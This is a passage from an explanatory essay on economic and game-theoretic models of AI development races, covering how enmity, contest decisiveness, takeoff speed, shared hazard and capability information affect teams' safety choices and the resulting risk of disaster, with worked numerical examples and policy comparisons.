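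Firms that already know their positions can agree on a smaller pledge. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25 and e = 0.5. Without a pledge, it would choose a safety level of 0.5. If w is 0.4, a pledge to donate 62.5% of the prize is just enough to make the leader choose full safety. Its expected payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the follower's rises from 0.25 to about 0.56.

Under Bova and colleagues' payoffs, a leader would often want to back out of an early pledge that covers the whole prize, although they conclude that firms which sign early will rarely want to do so. With w = 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under such a pledge. It would do better without the clause if its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens in about 72% of races in the main example. A leader that far ahead is fairly careful anyway, so if leaders withdrew whenever they would gain from it, the overall risk would be about 3%,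 still much lower than 23%, but the good causes would get nothing in most races.

The proposal also has practical limits. In the model, a single competitor can stop the clause from taking effect by refusing to sign. The winner must also keep its word, although the AI might give it the power to obstruct the courts. The model has only one winner and no development costs, so it cannot show whether investors would still pay for a project whose largest profits would go to others. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided, and they leave competitors other than firms to future work. Sharing military superiority with rivals would be much harder for a state than sharing profits would be for a company.

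## How much a small lead decides, and whether second place still counts

The phrase "winner-take-all" conflates three features of a race that can vary separately. The stake, measured by enmity (e), is how much a team loses by coming second. Decisiveness (m) is how strongly a small lead in performance raises a team's chance of winning. Finality is how completely the first arrival ends the contest, leaving later arrivals with no prize and no effect on the outcome.

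When two laboratories search more or less blindly for the same patentable drug, the stake is high but decisiveness is low, because the slightly better laboratory will often lose. When two firms sell nearly identical software, decisiveness may be high but finality low, because a slightly better product wins most of the customers this year, but the other firm can win them back next year.

In the 2013 model, the race is always fully decisive and fully final, so only the stake varies. Emery-Xu and colleagues (online 2023, in print 2024) relax both assumptions for a race between two states.

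### A contest with luck

Each team's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level (c − s). But performance now determines only the chance of winning:

chance that team 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and economists call the formula a logistic contest. Each team's chance of winning depends on m and the gap between the two performances. If one team leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 55% when m is 2, 60% when m is 4, 73% when m is 10 and over 99% when m is 50. When m is 0, each team has a 50% chance whatever the gap. As m grows without limit, the leading team's chance approaches 100%, which matches the 2013 model's rule that the leader always wins.

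Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a related parameter, κ, for the sensitivity of its contest.

The formula comes from the study of war. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected to Tullock's older formula, in which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Under that formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to a rival that commits anything, so two sides can never be at peace in equilibrium. If success depends on the difference between their efforts, a side that commits nothing still has some chance of winning. In an AI race, a fully careful team can then beat an equally capable reckless one, about 12% of the time with m = 2.

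Che and Gale noted in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (2000) that much of the earlier literature covered only contests whose outcomes were either infinitely sensitive to effort or relatively insensitive to it. The 2013 race model is at the infinitely sensitive extreme.

### Stake and decisiveness multiply

When teams know each other's capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues generally have to find the equilibrium by computer. But if the two teams are equally capable and know it, a short calculation from their model is enough to find it.

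The reasoning is the same as for the 2013 formula: teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further small cut, ε, equals the loss. Near a tie, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by about mε/4, and winning instead of losing is still worth es, so the expected gain is mεes/4. The expected loss is still ε/2. Setting the two equal gives

s = 2/(em),

up to the maximum of 1. With e = 1, the teams choose full safety at m = 2, a level of 0.5 at m = 4 and a level of 0.2 at m = 10. With e = 0.5 and m = 10, they choose 0.4.

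This is the 2013 formula for two teams, µ/(2e), with 4/m in place of µ. In the 2013 case, neither team could tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, because neither knew who was more capable. Here the teams know they are equally capable, but luck creates the same uncertainty.

The stake and decisiveness affect safety only through their product, so halving either one doubles the safety level, up to its maximum of 1. Neither a winner-take-all prize nor high decisiveness is enough by itself to make teams cut safety. Two teams take full care with e = 1 as long as m is 2 or less, and with m = 20 if e is 0.1. Anyone who argues that a winner-take-all race will be reckless therefore has to show both that losing is very bad for a team and that a small gain in speed would probably change who wins.

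Because the risk of disaster depends on the product of m and e, reducing one of them can achieve little when the other is large. If m is 4, an agreement that lowers e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. If m is 40, the same agreement cuts it only from 95% to 90%.

Hirshleifer found a similar product in his model of conflict, where two sides spend resources to win a prize. Neither side spends anything if the prize's value times the contest's sensitivity is 4 or less. In his example, a prize of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.04 give exactly 4, so neither side spends. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, states more generally that both sides stay inactive if the prize is small relative to the randomness of the contest. This also holds when luck follows a normal distribution, so the result doesn't depend on Hirshleifer's exact formula.

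The stake and decisiveness also multiply in the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, where two states choose between pausing and racing. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. Under their formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal states would both keep to a mutual pause only if a loss of control were at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers this threshold to about 0.8, and so does lowering W to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1. A pause would therefore be easier to sustain if the race were less decisive or the winner's advantage were smaller.

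Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. In practice, σ represents luck in the race. Doubt about whether anyone can finish might also discourage racing, but modeling that doubt would require an outcome in which nobody wins.

### Does more decisiveness always mean more risk?

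Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if teams know nobody's capability, or only their own, the risk of disaster rises with m unless the risk is zero. If everyone's capability is public, they prove only that the risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as m approaches zero, and it can fall in between. In their simulations with public information, the risk rises sharply with m at first but decreases slightly once m is above 20.

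To show why, the table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model, in three races between two teams with e = 1. In one race, µ is 1 and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. In the other two, both teams know both capabilities.

| Decisiveness (m) | Capabilities unknown | Teams known to be equal | One team known to be ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
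| 4 | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 42% | 80% | 18% |
| 20 | 46% | 90% | 14% |
| 100 | 49% | 98% | 5% |

When one team is well ahead, greater decisiveness makes cutting safety more rewarding but also makes an upset less likely. Between m = 2 and m = 10, the laggard's safety level falls from 0.64 to 0.11, and its chance of winning falls from 22% to 11%. At m = 100, it wins only 1% of the time. Once the laggard can rarely win by luck, the leader can take more care. In the limit, the leader takes full care and always wins, so the risk is zero.

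High decisiveness (m) is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close. For two equal teams, the risk approaches 100% as m grows. The overall risk with public information is an average over all possible gaps between the teams, so it need not rise steadily with m. The same paper finds that m affects whether a race is safer when capabilities are public or private.

In the model, m is a fixed number that both teams know. Real teams would have to guess it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that believes m is low might still cut safety because it thinks its rival believes m is high. The equal-team case supports this. If e is 1 and a team believes m is 2, it would take full care against a rival that shared this belief. If its rival instead believes m is 10 and chooses a safety level of 0.2, the team's best choice falls to about 0.69.

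### The atomic bomb as an illustration

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra unit of effort would improve a country's chances, so Emery-Xu and colleagues treat m as low in those years. At the time, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission.

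By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long uranium and plutonium bombs would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that the American and British governments now believed m was much higher. American spending on the bomb rose steeply, reaching 0.4% of GDP by 1944, while spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. The United States then went ahead with the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

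This fits the model but does not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that "quantifying this parameter is difficult", and they infer m from how confident officials and scientists sounded. Those people could have become more confident that a bomb was possible without thinking that a small lead would decide who built it first. The stake would also have risen at the same time, because the United States entered the war in December 1941. Since the stake and decisiveness multiply, a single history in which both rose can't show how much each contributed.

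The evidence about safety is also weak. Publishing results in a journal is a form of openness, not a precaution against accidents, and a government might start keeping secrets only to avoid helping Germany. The dates are unclear because, according to the article, scientists published major results as late as 1942, but American scientists concealed theirs from around 1940. The larger budget is irrelevant to the model's prediction about how a team divides a fixed effort between safety and performance. Teller's colleagues had also calculated that igniting the atmosphere was improbable, although they kept worrying until after the test.

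Another difficulty is that the Trinity test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. In the model, a team whose only rival has dropped out takes full care, whatever the value of m. If the test was reckless, other pressures, such as the continuing war with Japan or the momentum of a huge project, may explain it better than the race with Germany.

### Races that continue after the first arrival

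To let the loser's precautions affect the risk, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety level a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. The chance of avoiding disaster is then

γ × (winner's safety level) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety level).

At γ = 1 this is the original model, and at γ = 0.5 the two teams' precautions count equally.

The risk rises as the loser's weight increases. If e is 1 and the teams are equal and know it, the calculation above gives s = 2γ/m instead of 2/m. With m = 2.5, equal weights lower the safety level from 0.8 to 0.4 and raise the risk from 20% to 60%. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a public-good effect, in which part of the benefit of a team's precautions goes to its rival. When teams differ in ability and know at least their own capability, the loser also tends to be the less careful team, which adds to the risk.

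They prove this result for teams that know nobody's capability, but rely on simulations, with e at 0.9 and m at 5 or 10, for teams that know everyone's. In further simulations with public information, the danger grew faster with enmity when m was high and the loser's precautions carried a large weight. Such a race can be close to maximum danger even when enmity is fairly low.

These weights always add up to 1, so they imperfectly represent a race that continues. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.8, the formula gives a 20% risk whatever γ is. But if both teams eventually deploy their own AI, and each AI has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 36%. The formula leaves out the added danger of a second deployment because it treats the two teams as jointly affecting one risk.

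Jensen and colleagues do include it, in a version of their model where every team can cause a disaster independently. In the race above with e = 1 and m = 2.5, the teams would still choose 0.8. The rival's AI would reduce the value of winning by the same proportion whatever precautions a team took, so the team would have no new reason to change them. The risk would still rise from 20% to 36%, because two teams could cause a disaster instead of one.

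Rewarding second place therefore does not automatically make a race safer. If the second team still gets a good share of the benefits, the stake is lower and the teams have less reason to cut safety. But the second team is then more likely to finish its own AI and deploy it. Suppose a consolation prize leads both teams to raise their safety level from 0.8 to 0.85, and the loser then deploys as well. The risk rises from 20% to about 28%. To keep it at 20%, both teams would have to raise their safety level to about 0.89. A consolation prize that the loser receives without deploying anything, such as a share of the winner's profits, would lower the stake without adding the risk of a second deployment.

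A company can also "win" a race while its rival still deploys a system. Hirshleifer noted that his formula could describe either each side's chance of taking the whole prize or the share of the prize that each side gets. A contest for revenue between two AI companies might be very decisive, with a slightly better product earning almost all the revenue. But if the weaker company kept its system running, either system could still cause a disaster.

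The model by Roussel and colleagues ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence. They list this as one of its limitations, because the loser might continue and build its own, which would affect both the probability of losing control and each state's choice between pausing and racing.

Which team an outsider should help can also depend on whether only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues consider two teams that disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. They find that if only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, giving cheap computing power to the more worried team reduces the risk more than giving it to the other. This no longer holds if every team can cause a disaster independently. A likely reason is that the subsidy makes the worried team more likely to win, which gives little protection if its rival deploys a dangerous system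 anyway. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for a range of assumptions but did not prove them in general.

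## How takeoff speed enters the models

Once it begins, a fast takeoff could bring the end of a race closer, make a month's lead worth more, and leave teams less time to learn how to make the AI safe.

The 2013 model does not represent time, but two later models do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) varies the distance to the finish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan dated November 2026, models AI companies month by month through the takeoff.

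### A race in rounds

In Han and colleagues' game, a team must complete W rounds of development to win a prize, B. The teams also sell products along the way, dividing a market worth b each round in proportion to their speed. A careful team pays a safety cost, c, every round. A hurried team avoids that cost and works f times as fast, so it finishes after W/f rounds.

A team that always hurries faces two risks. With probability p, it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. In each round, its lack of care may also be discovered, in which case it sells nothing that round. In the main version of the game, a disaster hurts only the team at fault.

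Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to model how behaviour spreads through a population by imitation, instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium. Teams race in pairs and tend to copy others that earn more, with some random error. Roughly speaking, haste spreads if hurried teams would earn more on average than careful ones in a population split evenly between the two.

The table gives a team's average payoff per round, calculated from their formulas with B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and f = 1.5. The chance of disaster is 60% and the chance of exposure is 50% per round. Only the distance to the finish differs between the columns.

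| | Finish near (W = 100) | Finish far (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams take care | 51 | 1.0 |
| Both teams hurry | 31 | 0.6 |
| The team hurries, its rival takes care | 60 | 0.5 |
| The team takes care, its rival hurries | 2 | 1.8 |

When the finish is near, the prize makes up almost all of the payoff. A careful team racing a hurried one loses the prize and keeps only a few sales. In an evenly split population, careful teams average about 26 and hurried teams about 46, so haste spreads until every team hurries and gets 31, instead of the 51 each would get if all were careful. When the finish is far away, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's income, so a hurried team risks its sales for very little, and care spreads.

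### Where haste spreads against everyone's interest

For a near finish, Han and colleagues find two thresholds. Mutual care pays better than mutual haste if

p > 1 − 1/f,

but care spreads by imitation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3f).

With f = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there, because haste prevails even though all the teams would do better with care. Above 78%, care spreads without regulation because haste is too dangerous for the team itself.

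Haste can spread even where mutual care is a Nash equilibrium. If the chance of disaster is 70%, a team that hurries against a careful rival earns about 45 per round, less than the 51 it would earn by staying careful. But careful teams earn so little against hasty ones that hasty teams still earn more on average in a mixed population.

Han and colleagues also include teams that take care in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. Such reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but in this model it doesn't change the thresholds when the finish is near, because one careful round is enough to lose the prize to a rival that hurried from the start.

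When the chance of disaster is below 33%, teams earn more if they all rush than if they all take care, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would do harm in that range. This conclusion depends on averaging each team's earnings over the rounds it takes to finish, which makes a prize worth more if it arrives sooner. If they counted the total prize instead, rushing together would only add a risk of losing it, and taking care together would be better at any positive chance of disaster. They also measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else.

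The same caution applies to their most surprising result, that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking when the finish is far away. If the chance of disaster in the far column were 20% instead of 60%, two hurried teams would earn 1.2 each, more than the 1.0 that two careful teams earn. But each team does better by taking care whatever its rival does, because exposure costs a hurried team half its sales. Care therefore spreads, and the teams end up slightly poorer than if both had hurried. Whether that is bad for the public depends on what the precautions protect.

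Part of the far-finish result also comes from a questionable step in the payoff formula. With no chance of exposure, the strategy of copying a rival spreads whenever the chance of disaster is above 25%, although hurrying by both teams gives higher payoffs up to 50%. The formula assigns the copying teams no risk of disaster, even when they hurry for almost the whole race because their rival does. If they ran the same risk as the rival, both thresholds would be 50%.

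The near-finish result is more robust. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one team hurries and takes the prize. The lower threshold stays at 33%, so the dilemma zone grows. Neither threshold changes if a disaster also destroys a careful rival's earnings, because a careful team that loses a short race has few earnings to lose.

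The pattern of competition matters more. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same game on networks, where each team competes only with its neighbours. Little changed when every team had the same number of rivals, but when a few teams had very many rivals and most had few, haste became much less common, whether the finish was near or far. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might then influence the whole population through a few well-connected teams.

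W measures the distance to the finish, which is not quite the same as takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff could still be decades away. For teams that always take care or always hurry, W affects the results only through B/W, the prize per round. A prize of 10,000 that is 100 rounds away therefore has the same effect as a prize of one million that is 10,000 rounds away. The model can explain why a team might hurry when a large prize is close, but it leaves out the safety research that a longer race would allow time for.

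### A race through the takeoff

Gan's model focuses on safety research. The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each team divides its computing power among improving its AI, safety research and serving customers. The team chooses a constant share for improving its AI, while Gan fixes the safety share at 5%. Three teams that each put 50% into improving their AI finish the takeoff in 18 months.

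If a team halves the share of its computing power that it uses for research, from 50% to 25%, its arrival time rises only from 18 months to about 22. The delay is small partly because the team's total computing power doubles every six months regardless of this share, so a slower team has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Research also has diminishing returns, and quadrupling the computing power used for it only doubles its pace.

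The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI is and how quickly it is improving. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger at every later stage. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Delay therefore reduces risk by giving teams more safety knowledge when they reach each dangerous stage, but adds risk by keeping them at that stage longer.

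Gan combines these effects in V, the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If V is 8.3% (0.083), one more month lowers H to about 1.30 and the risk to about 73%.

A disaster at any team ruins them all. Otherwise, one team wins a commercial prize, and every team, including the winner, keeps a business worth a third of that prize. A loser therefore ends up with a quarter of what the winner has, so enmity (e) would be 0.75. The contest's sensitivity, κ, works like decisiveness (m) but applies to a lead measured in months. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a team's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A team one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time.

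### The price of a month's delay

At a symmetric equilibrium, the teams stop speeding up when the value of a month reaches a hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The calibration assumes three teams (N = 3), a monthly discount rate of 0.25% (r = 0.25%), and a prize worth half of the industry's total value (π = 0.5).

Suppose one of three evenly matched teams speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Getting its money sooner makes its payoff worth 0.25% more. Its chance of winning the prize rises from about 33.3% to 35%, which adds another 2.5%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

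The same month also adds V/3 to the cumulative hazard of disaster, since this team is responsible for only a third of the industry's hazard, and this lowers the team's own expected payoff by about V/3. The team gains from speeding up as long as V/3 is less than 2.75%, so it stops only when V reaches 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

Each of the two rivals also loses V/3, and the hazard externality consists of these losses, which the team ignores. Under a rule that set the same speed for every team, all three losses would count. Moving faster together would not improve any team's chance of winning the prize, so the only gain from an earlier arrival would be the 0.25% from discounting. The teams would therefore accept another month of delay whenever it reduced cumulative hazard by more than 0.25%, rather than the 8.3% required when each team chooses its own speed.

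Gan splits the racing hurdle into 0.25 points from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The table shows what this split implies for takeoff length and the probability of disaster.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing teams | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest half as sensitive (κ halved) | 8% | 29 | 49% |
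| Contest twice as sensitive (κ doubled) | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| No reward for arriving early (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Doubling κ adds only six points of risk, partly because the teams reach a limit. Since 5% of computing power is reserved for safety, they can't put more than 95% into capability research.

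The common rule in the table almost stops capability research, even though it maximizes only the teams' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. Most of its benefit requires years of delay, which may be hard to achieve with rules in one country. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted. If a rule could hold for only 12 months, the relevant comparison would be between 75% and 47%, which is still a large difference.

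### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

Removing the contest while keeping the hazard externality lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower it to 6%, so the contest seems to account for about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination.

The contest accounts for much less of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first. If each team took full account of the harm its speed does to its rivals but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would fall from 8.25% to 2.75%. The teams would put 3.1% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 33%. Also removing the contest would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders.

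The order matters because the two forces multiply. A month's lead in the contest is worth 2.5% to a team, and this becomes 7.5% in the hurdle only because the team ignores two thirds of the harm. Neither force alone produces a race at 50%, so it is misleading to quote the 91% as the share of the danger that a winner-take-all prize causes.

The split also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is to begin with. When Gan refits the model to a racing risk of 25%, the contest's share is 69% if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, for an average of 44%. A common rule would still lower the risk to about 4%.

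### More teams, shared findings and one team's restraint

The hurdle rises with the number of teams, because each team ignores a larger share of the harm and has more rivals to take the prize from. It is 5.0% with two teams, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Over the same range, the share of computing power spent on capability research rises from 11% to 50% and then to the 95% limit, and the probability of disaster rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

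These figures assume that adding a team divides the same total hazard among more teams. If each new team instead adds its own hazard, the share of the harm that each team ignores no longer grows with the number of teams. Adding teams can then lead each one to slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one team to five.

Open source could remove both the contest and the hazard externality, at least in the ideal case where every team publishes its capability findings immediately. No team could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each team's research would also advance the whole industry by the same amount, so a team would weigh the full added danger against the full gain from an earlier arrival. The teams would therefore slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule.

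In practice, publication is slower and less complete than in the model. A delay before release gives the publishing team a temporary lead, and research kept private brings back part of the race. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Still, the AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in its proposal to require companies to publish the results of a minimum amount of safety research. The requirement is partly meant to ensure that a company which used the computing power set aside for this research to improve its AI would supply all of that computing power itself but share the benefit with its competitors.

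One team slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view in the industry that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one of three teams slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals lower their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The slower team would arrive roughly four years after its rivals and, by the model's formula, have about a 1% chance of winning the prize. The industry is right that slowing down alone would hurt the company, but the reduction in risk would be considerable for everyone else.

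### Safety effort and the White House Accord

Teams in the 2013 model race by taking less care. In Gan's model, racing leaves teams less time for safety research, but the share of computing power they give to it is fixed. The share has to be fixed because the payoffs leave out revenue from customers. With no revenue to lose, a team that could choose its share would move all the computing power that serves its customers into safety. The model therefore can't show whether competition would make teams cut their safety effort.

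If every team in the model must have a safety share of 25%, the three teams raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. The teams offset part of the added safety by racing faster. They also race faster if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk to 63% at the old speed, but at the new speed the risk falls only to 66%.

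Gan uses these results to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company commits to controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

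The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the hurdle at 8.3% and does not slow the race. Audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort, though the model doesn't represent the audits themselves. If an auditor's finding led a company to stop training until it had fixed a problem, the accord would delay that company, but the text as Gan describes it doesn't guarantee such a pause.

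The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share for serving customers as well as one for safety. In its example, these are 70% and 25%, which leaves 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every team's capability research to 5% lowers the risk to 40%, even if safety also stays at 5%. This limit lowers the risk in the model more than a fivefold increase in safety effort with no limit on speed.

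### Where the numbers come from

The starting assumptions of an 18-month takeoff, three companies and a 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers gave median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

Gan also based the strength of the contest on an assumption rather than a measurement. He assumed that racing teams would put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the κ that made this an equilibrium. At that speed the value of a month is 8.3%, of which discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. The fit can't distinguish a sensitive contest from a large prize, because only the product of κ and π affects the hurdle. If the full-speed risk were below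 about 12%, no value of κ would fit, since discounting and the hazard externality alone would push the teams past 50%.

The most important assumption is that teams can use extra time to make their systems safer. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only extend their exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing teams nor a common rule would slow development. Gan sets the rate of learning by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a broader policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Companies could stay under the cap by using safer designs or closer monitoring as well as by waiting. Attributing the whole reduction to a pause probably makes delay look more useful than the original example implied.

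A simplification with the opposite effect is that each team in the model keeps the same research share throughout. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three months at full speed. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in a takeoff is worth more, because the danger is greater and more capable AIs can help with safety research. It notes that a constant limit on research gains most of its extra time early, when time matters less. A rule that concentrated the delay near the end might therefore reduce risk by a similar amount in much less than 69 months.

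### Shorter and longer takeoffs

Gan also varies the length of the takeoff while keeping κ at 0.075 per month. The first column gives the takeoff length at a 50% research share, and the other columns give the result when the three teams choose their own speed or follow a common rule.

| Takeoff at 50% research (months) | Research share when racing | Length when racing (months) | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
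|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 7 | 77% | 10% |
| 12 | 95% | 9 | 79% | 8% |
| 18 | 50% | 18 | 75% | 6% |
| 24 | 37% | 26 | 70% | 5% |
| 36 | 33% | 39 | 66% | 4% |

Teams race harder when the takeoff is short. In Han and colleagues' game, a near finish encourages haste because the prize outweighs ordinary income, but here it does so because waiting becomes more dangerous. A short takeoff spreads the same total hazard over fewer months, so a team avoids more of it with each month it saves. At a 50% research share, this adds 6.4% a month to the benefit of hurrying in a 9-month takeoff and 2.6% in an 18-month one. The benefit of an extra month's safety knowledge is about 11% in both, so the net benefit of waiting a month is only about half as large in the shorter takeoff.

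For takeoffs under about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium. A team whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by racing at the limit. Gan's original fit fails for these takeoffs, but with κ held at its usual value, the teams still have an incentive to race and go as fast as they can.

The table probably understates how much takeoff speed matters. Gan readjusts the hazard in each row so that a race at 50% always carries a 75% risk, which cancels most of the harm from having less time to learn. He also keeps the reward for a month's lead constant because he says it depends on the market. But a month's lead creates a larger capability gap when AI is improving faster. If κ were therefore lower in slow takeoffs, the teams in the bottom rows would race less, and the difference between fast and slow takeoffs would be larger.

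## What teams know about each other's capabilities

The formula s = µ/(en) applies to teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. AI companies now know a good deal about their own systems and something about their rivals', so the other two cases in the 2013 paper are closer to their situation. With private information, each team knows its own capability but only that its rivals' lie between 0 and µ. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

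Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams learn more. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm from true information. Their formulas contain an exception, and later work shows that the conclusion is even weaker when luck affects the race.

### Private information: weak teams gamble

Emery-Xu and colleagues think private information is the more realistic case for rival states, which have strong reasons to hide what they can do. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities left off most maps.

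A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its safety level to it. In equilibrium, each team chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams therefore take more care. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4.

As before, the equilibrium is the point where the gain from a small cut in safety equals the loss. If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both follow the rule s = x/2, each team's score is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.6 scores 0.3 and beats any rival whose capability is below 0.6, so it wins 60% of the time. If it cuts its safety from 0.30 to 0.29, its score rises to 0.31, and it also beats rivals with capabilities between 0.60 and 0.62. It meets such a rival 2% of the time, and winning is worth about 0.3, so these extra wins raise its expected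 payoff by about 0.006. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the 60% of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.006.

A weak team takes risks because it has less to lose. If its capability is only 0.2, cutting safety by 0.01 still wins it an extra 2% of races, while the added risk takes only 0.002 off its expected payoff because it would seldom have won. It keeps cutting until its safety level reaches 0.1, where winning is worth so little that another cut would not raise its expected payoff.

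The capability weight, µ, does not appear in the rule because changing it scales the gain and the loss equally. If µ doubled, a team with a given capability would be half as likely to beat a single rival and half as likely to find that rival just ahead. A higher µ still lowers the overall risk because it makes a highly capable winner more likely.

Even the most capable team takes no more care than it would if it knew nothing about capabilities. Weak teams take risks, which brings their scores closer to those of strong teams. In the example, capabilities span a range of 1, but scores span only 0.5. A team can therefore overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, so strong teams limit their own precautions.

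### Public information: the leader's margin

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead in capability over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 if e is 1, 0.4 if e is 0.5, and 1 if e is 0.2 or less.

This is the most care the leader can take without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. To win, the second team must make up for its lower capability by taking less care, so its safety level must be below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to concede as long as

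(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it and conceding only 0.3, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 and conceding 0.2, so it would not gain from overtaking.

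Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in this case the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes the two teams' scores equal. The model gives ties to the leader, but the leader would lose if it took any more care. The second team never wins, so its low safety level cannot cause a disaster directly, but it stops the leader from being more careful.

The leader's absolute capability no longer affects how much safety it chooses. Two highly capable teams that are exactly level both choose zero safety, while two weak teams may be safe if one is well ahead of the other. Teams below second place also have no effect on the leader's choice.

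### Comparing the risks

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's chance of causing a disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. With private information, if k stands for en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is

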